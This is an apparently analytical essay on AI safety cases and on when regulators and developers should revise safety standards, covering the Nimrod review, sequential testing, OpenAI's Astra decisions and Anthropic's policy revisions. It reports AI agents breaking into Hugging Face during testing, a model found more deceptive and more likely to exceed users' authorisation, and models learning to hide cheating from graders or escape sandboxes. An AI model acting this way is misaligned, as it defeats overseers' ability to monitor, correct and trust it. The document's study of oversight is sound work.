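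The developer should list in advance the changes that would reopen the case. For the chatbot, these should include further training, access to new tools and a new group of users. Discovering that a safeguard wasn't running should also reopen the case. Anthropic, for example, raised its risk rating after finding its weapons filters switched off. An expiry date would help with gradual changes, such as users getting better at prompting.

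Traditional safety engineering gives less scrutiny to updates than to the original release, according to McDermid and colleagues. This would be a bad practice to copy for AI, because an update can give a system new abilities.

Experience after release can strengthen or weaken a safety case even if nobody is harmed. An early version of Google DeepMind's safety framework asked for a safety case showing that incidents would stay below a set number. McDermid and colleagues object that for the worst harms, any number above zero seems too high. They suggest instead counting how often a safeguard had to act, which would make sense if several safeguards had to fail before anyone was hurt.

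### The Nimrod

A bad safety case can do harm by reassuring people. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The Nimrod Review (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed the plane was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case had become paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave concluded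 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss of the plane.

Thirty years of flying was only weak evidence that a rare fire would not happen, and it gave people a reason to stop looking for fire hazards. An AI developer that relies on its experience with earlier models could make the same mistake.

Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", to make people concentrate on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. They also criticise an influential AI paper for suggesting that regulators review both kinds of case, since Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases. This history isn't a strong objection to reviewing both, because paying a separate team to argue that the system is dangerous would directly address what went wrong with the Nimrod, whatever the document is called.

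### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

The Nimrod accident shows that a safety case can fail badly, but one accident can't show whether safety cases help on average. McDermid and colleagues, who are experienced safety engineers, think safety cases have worked well in many industries, including aerospace and healthcare, but their judgement doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, complained in 2011 that most papers on safety cases offered opinions or advice on writing them, with little data on whether the cases worked.

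Comparisons of accident rates before and after safety cases were introduced are hard to interpret. In 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and Britain later made safety cases compulsory for offshore platforms. But Britain had also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and oil companies had their own reasons to improve after the disaster. Any fall in accidents could come from these factors as well as from the safety cases.

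An experiment on reviewers would be more practical. Researchers could plant serious flaws in the design of an AI system, then give half of the reviewers a safety case and the other half the same test results without the argument. If the reviewers with the safety case found fewer flaws, the argument would be misleading them. This would also test an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The experiment wouldn't measure accidents, but it could give an answer within months.

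### What AI developers left out

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. In other industries, the case begins with the earliest design decisions and continues until the product is retired. AI proposals mostly concern the decision to release a finished model, and their claim of safety rests on testers having found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers support a safety claim with the design choices that make a crash unlikely as well as with test results.

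The usual reason for adopting safety cases in AI is that other industries have used them successfully. That experience no longer supports the conclusion if AI developers leave out the methods those industries used. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document serves only to approve decisions already made. They also think a company's safety culture may matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand, and reject the suggestion that it matters mainly for less capable systems.

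One example of a safety case begins with the claim that a system doesn't lead to a catastrophe in its intended setting. It then covers two hazards: the model could help people with weapons of mass destruction, or it could be deceptively aligned, meaning that it only appears to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, the developer has to describe its controls during development, at release and afterwards. The controls for the weapons hazard include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to limit harmful answers, checking users' identities and monitoring the model's output.

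Each control in the example has a placeholder result, such as an "X%" decrease in harmful answers. The example doesn't specify how large X has to be, which is the hardest question for a regulator. A filter that removes 90% of the dangerous material might leave enough for an attacker.

One reasonable reply to the criticism about testing is that safety cases for AI have to rely more on tests of the finished model, because nobody understands a neural network as well as engineers understand a plane. The criticism also applies less to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which covers development as well as release and, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, briefly discusses the rest of a system's life. But they are right that a safety case should include development, if only because a model can cause harm before its release, as when agents that were still being tested broke into Hugging Face.

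### Before a training run continues

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well.

The post offers initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes many of them. The table shows how each guideline could fit into a safety case and a doubt it would leave open.

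| OpenAI's recommendation | Claim it could support | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up the training tasks and penalise attempts to exploit them | Training doesn't reward cheating | Some cheating may look like honest work |
| Track whether the model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block progress | Test results reflect its usual behaviour | The model may recognise a test without mentioning it |
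| Hide the model's reasoning from automated graders | The model hasn't learned to disguise its reasoning | It may learn this in some other way |
| Use versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service it can reach | The model can't escape | A later version may find a new gap |
| Store transcripts where nobody can alter them | Investigators can reconstruct what happened | Nobody may think to investigate |
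| Monitor actions live, alert staff and pause the run automatically | Staff can prevent serious harm | The monitor may miss the action |

The third recommendation means the grader will catch less cheating than it would if it could read the model's reasoning. But if the grader gives a low score whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down. The people monitoring the run would then lose some of their best evidence.

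These measures would probably make training safer, but a safety case also needs an argument that together they reduce the risk enough, and a statement of how much is enough. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines also don't cover the use of a model after training, inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice.

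In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public use. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A standard should also require a reviewer from outside the organisation, with access to the evidence and the power to stop a run. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, so the reviewer would need to be willing to reject a case that everyone else wanted to approve.

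OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. These tests compared the model with its predecessor, and it is much easier to show that a model has got worse than to show that it is acceptably safe.

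## Deciding when to revise a standard

A regulator that suspects a standard is out of date can err by tightening a sound rule, which costs money and keeps systems from people who would benefit from them, or by keeping an unsound rule, which lets harm continue. The risks are reversed when it considers relaxing a rule. When evidence is scarce, the regulator can make one mistake less likely only by making the other more likely, so it has to compare the consequences of each.

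### How the costs set the evidence required

Tightening a rule makes sense when:

**P(unsound) × harm prevented > P(sound) × cost of tightening needlessly**

Suppose a stricter rule would cost developers $10 million in delays and extra testing. If the current rule is unsound, the harm prevented by the stricter one would exceed its cost by $190 million. The regulator should tighten the rule if it sees more than a 5% chance that the current one is unsound. If the harm prevented would exceed the cost by only $10 million, the regulator should wait until that chance exceeds 50%.

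A regulator that demands 95% confidence before tightening any rule treats a needless change as 19 times as bad as a continuing failure. That might be right for a change that would close a useful medical service, but it is hard to defend for one that makes a developer keep its logs for longer.

The calculation counts only the harm that the new rule would prevent, which may be less than its drafters expect. Child-resistant caps, for example, prevented less harm than expected because adults left some of them off.

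### Testing the failure rate as evidence arrives

Suppose a standard assumes that systems which meet it fail once per million tasks, and the regulator would tighten it if the rate were ten per million. To keep the risk of tightening the standard needlessly and the risk of failing to tighten it when needed at 5% or less each, a test of fixed length would need about 630,000 tasks. If failures come early, the regulator shouldn't have to wait for the rest of the test. But it also can't check the results every day and stop when they look convincing, because repeated checks make a wrong decision more likely.

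The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War with a sequential test, which allows a decision after any task. The regulator calculates how much more likely the record so far would be at the higher failure rate than at the lower one. After k failures in n tasks, this is approximately:

**Likelihood ratio = 10^k × e^(−0.000009n)**

Each failure multiplies the ratio by ten, and each success reduces it very slightly. If the regulator tolerates a 5% chance of error in each direction, it concludes that the higher failure rate is the true one when the ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05), and that the lower rate is when the ratio falls to 1/19.

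| Failures so far | Accept ten per million if they occur within | Accept one per million after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not possible | 327,000 tasks |
| 1 | Not possible | 583,000 tasks |
| 2 | 184,000 tasks | 839,000 tasks |
| 3 | 440,000 tasks | 1,095,000 tasks |

Two early failures are enough to reject the lower rate, but accepting it takes about 327,000 tasks without a failure. One failure cancels the evidence from about 256,000 successes.

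Accepting the lower rate means only that the record fits one failure per million tasks much better than it fits ten. A system that fails three times per million tasks would still have a 37% chance of completing 327,000 without a failure. By the rule of three, the upper bound after such a run is about nine failures per million.

The regulator can adjust the test according to how harmful each kind of error would be. If keeping an unsound rule would be much worse than tightening a sound one, it might accept a 20% chance of tightening needlessly to reduce the chance of keeping an unsound rule to 1%. One failure in the first 78,000 tasks would then be enough to tighten the rule, and concluding that the rule is sound would take 487,000 tasks without a failure.

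Like the rule of three, the test assumes that failures are independent and that staff notice them all. If they notice only half, accepting the lower rate takes 654,000 tasks without a recorded failure. Recent tasks shouldn't count until any harm has had time to surface. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, nobody should wait for a second failure before revising the standard.

### What one failure should change

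Regulators often have to respond to a single failure. How far it should move their estimate depends on how much evidence the estimate already rested on. A Bayesian analysis can express the earlier evidence as a number of tasks:

**New estimate = (earlier failures + new failures) / (earlier tasks + new tasks)**

Suppose the earlier estimate was one failure per million tasks, and the system then fails once in 100,000 tasks. If the earlier estimate is given the same weight as a million observed tasks, it counts as one failure, and the new estimate is 2/1,100,000, or about 1.8 per million. If it is given the weight of only ten thousand tasks, it counts as a hundredth of a failure, and the new estimate is 1.01/110,000, or about 9 per million.

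People may disagree about how to respond to an incident because they give different weight to earlier experience with the system. Experience with an older version should count for less than experience with the current one. A failure should therefore usually cause more concern a week after a major update than the same failure would a year after it, though many AI models don't stay in service for a year.

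How the failure came to the regulator's attention also matters. If a regulator oversees 50 systems that each handle 100,000 tasks and fail on average once per million tasks, it should expect about five failures in total. Applying the formula only to a system that failed would exaggerate the danger, so the regulator should first check whether the whole group is failing more often than expected.

### Triggers that need no failure

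One reason to revise a standard before anyone has been harmed is that evidence has refuted a tested generalisation the standard relied on. Gaspar Kani's laboratory tests on large concrete beams gave engineers such a reason, and OpenAI's comparison of agents' test scores with their behaviour at work gave AI regulators another.

Another trigger is a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which stricter safeguards are required. A threshold can take effect before the first failure because it is based on what a model could do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve AI companies. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight specify conditions for halting development.

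OpenAI's policy has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model.

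### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first model at that level and said that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. It began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later.

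Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes some of the new safeguards. OpenAI now monitors everything Astra does during a task, including its written reasoning, and requires the model to go through an alignment evaluation before more staff can use it. (Chris Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.)

OpenAI's decision in August depended on whether its rule required proof that Astra had reached the Critical threshold or proof that it had not. If its experts thought there was a 20% chance that it had, the first rule would have let OpenAI continue as before, while the second would have required it to act. The second rule was better here because restricting the model by mistake would have done much less harm than continuing by mistake. If Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, OpenAI could have lifted the controls after losing a few weeks of some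 internal work, but it could not have undone an attack by a model that escaped in the meantime.

OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, which gave the company a reason to take the possibility seriously. It might not have acted without a failure to prompt it.

"Cannot rule out" is also too vague for a standard. No test can reduce the probability to zero, so a strict reading would put every advanced model permanently above the threshold. A standard could instead require action when independent assessors put the probability above a stated figure, such as 5%. The assessors would still have to use judgement, but others could compare their past estimates with later test results.

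The threshold also didn't determine which safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI itself decided that Astra's safeguards met this requirement.

### Acting on thin evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so policymakers may impose useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

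In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against demanding strong evidence before regulating, because this leads people to neglect harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent, and favours the companies that hold most of the data. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They want the first AI rules to produce evidence, for example by requiring companies to document their systems and report incidents.

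Anthropic's experience with biological risk supports the concern about delay. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous capabilities, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous (Anthropic, 2026). Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so a regulator that waited for conclusive evidence about each model would act too late.

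The case for evidence-based policy is that a rule needs more support than a plausible story about harm. People can tell such stories about almost any technology, and a rule based on a wrong one may divert effort from real dangers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks too. A ban on any action that might cause serious harm could forbid both releasing a medical AI system and withholding it.

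Precautionary measures can also cause deaths. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), estimated that the higher prices led people to use less heating, and that the extra deaths from cold exceeded the deaths from the accident.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. A requirement to keep logs or report incidents does little harm if the feared risk turns out to be small, and it produces the evidence that critics of precaution want. Limited evidence is enough to justify such a requirement, but banning a useful product takes much more, unless the possible harm is enormous. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how likely a catastrophe is and whether a temporary restriction would really be temporary, and better procedures can't settle either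 question.

Lehane argues for early action, writing that "the greater risk now is waiting too long". In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support, because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. It changed its position without waiting for harm. But OpenAI has an interest in which rules pass, so its support is only modest evidence that these bills are good.

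### Scheduled reviews and expiry dates

Regulators can also commit to revisiting a standard on a fixed date. This helps most when failures are hidden, because no event will prompt a review. The table gives the normal review schedules of some standards bodies and, for comparison, two that apply to AI developers.

| Document | Normal review | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| International standards from ISO | Within five years | No automatic expiry |
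| American National Standards | Within five years | Lose their status after ten years |
| ASTM standards for materials and products | Within five years | Withdrawn after eight years |
| IEEE engineering standards | Within ten years | Become inactive |
| Safety frameworks under California's SB 53 | Every year | The developer breaks the law |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Every three to six months | The company breaks its own policy |

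Reviewing a standard every five years is reasonable for the dimensions of a bolt, but AI systems change much faster. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI risks, was published in December 2023, and its first regular review isn't due until 2028. If a developer replaces its main model every six months, it will go through about ten generations before then. Standards bodies can revise a document early, but they work by consensus, and a revision often takes years.

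Very frequent reviews cause problems too. Anthropic originally tested its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. It once finished a round three days late and later said the extra time had improved the tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months because the old schedule had led staff to repeat tests instead of improving them.

The new schedule also required a fresh assessment whenever effective computing power, a measure that combines hardware and better methods, had increased fourfold. Combining this threshold with a time limit is sensible because assessments at regular intervals can detect gradual changes in how people use a model, while the threshold triggers an assessment after a sudden jump in the model itself.

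An expiry date puts more pressure on a regulator than a review does, because the rule ends unless somebody renews it. That can be dangerous when the rule protects people. The US programme that required high-risk chemical sites to guard against terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it, although nobody had shown that the danger had passed.

For AI, putting an expiry date on the permission to operate would usually be safer than putting one on the rule. A certificate for a hospital's AI system could expire after six months or at the next major update, whichever came first. If the developer or regulator then did nothing, the system would lose its approval, and the rule protecting patients would stay in force.

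### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is a useful record of how a standard changes without outcome data. The company published it in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The original policy was built on "if-then" commitments. Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, and would pause training if its safeguards couldn't keep up.

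The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives reasons for most changes. The table sorts the major changes by whether the stated reason concerned risk, practicability or competition.

| Version | Change | Stated reason | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and operate independently prompts more tests, not automatic safeguards | The level first chosen wouldn't require stricter safeguards | Risk |
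| 2.0 | New threshold for speeding up AI research | Progress could outpace efforts to assess and manage risk | Risk |
| 2.0 | A case that the model is well below a threshold replaces tests fixed in advance | Fixed tests may miss new risks, and the best tests change often | Risk and practicability |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Capabilities don't fall into neat levels | Practicability |
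| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by the few staff capable of it adds little to the risk | Risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards | One company can't achieve the safeguards alone, and rivals might continue | Practicability and competition |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | A better match to the threat | Risk |
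| 3.4, July 2026 | The AI research threshold doesn't apply if overall progress is steady or slowing | A steady trend needn't lead to runaway acceleration, and the threshold was hard to define | Risk and practicability |

None of these reasons is a harm that a model had caused. Even the reasons classed as risk mostly describe a new analysis of the danger, without new measurements. Anthropic may well have been right about insiders, for example, but it narrowed that security standard in the same month it first had to apply it. An outsider can't easily tell whether the analysis or the approaching deadline led to the change.

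### The dispute over version 3.0

Version 3.0 was the most controversial revision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In it, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only if the company has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

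In its announcement, Anthropic gave three main reasons. It had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had become less interested in regulating safety. And some of the safeguards it might need later, such as protecting models from the most capable state hackers, were beyond what any one company could provide.

The policy also gives a competitive reason. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the policy, however, this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore relaxed its commitment because of a forecast about its rivals, without having found that the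 models were safer.

Critics mostly objected that people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and outsiders have to trust the company's judgement.

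One Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but it accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. A reader replied in the post's LessWrong discussion that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times.

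Anthropic had the right to change its policy, and its argument about competition is plausible, since a pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals were close behind. But a commitment that the company can remove when it becomes hard to keep gives the public little protection in the situation it was meant for. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its reasons for a major change to its safety framework, but no outsider has to approve the change. A stronger rule would let developers tighten their standards immediately but require an independent body to approve any relaxation.

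### A threshold at twice the speed

The limits of the revised policy became clearer in November 2026, when Anthropic reached one of its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. This threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, and automating research could plausibly account for much of the increase.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that acts on the best estimate would treat this as just under the threshold of 2. A rule that acts unless a doubling can be ruled out would treat the threshold as crossed, and one that requires proof of a doubling would not. The policy doesn't specify which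 rule to use, and that choice matters more here than whether the threshold is 2 or 2.1.

Experts read the evidence differently. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

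On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

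If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, the determination came nearly four months late. Anthropic had warned investors that it had not always noticed such acceleration promptly and might miss it again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Outsiders can't fully check the timing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed details from METR's report about what was driving the acceleration, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify.

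Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold has limited automatic consequences. Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers models meeting the threshold and leaves out important information. It must delay development only if the conditions about its competitors also apply.

At the end of November, Anthropic announced measures that went beyond these automatic requirements. It paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the six-week delay proactive and said no safety or security risk had prompted it.

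The 14-day wait can work without outcome data because it applies to every new model, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Two weeks is too short to reveal slow harms, but it gives staff time to test the model before it influences its successors. For the wait to be a safety standard, Anthropic would also have to state in advance which test results would extend it.
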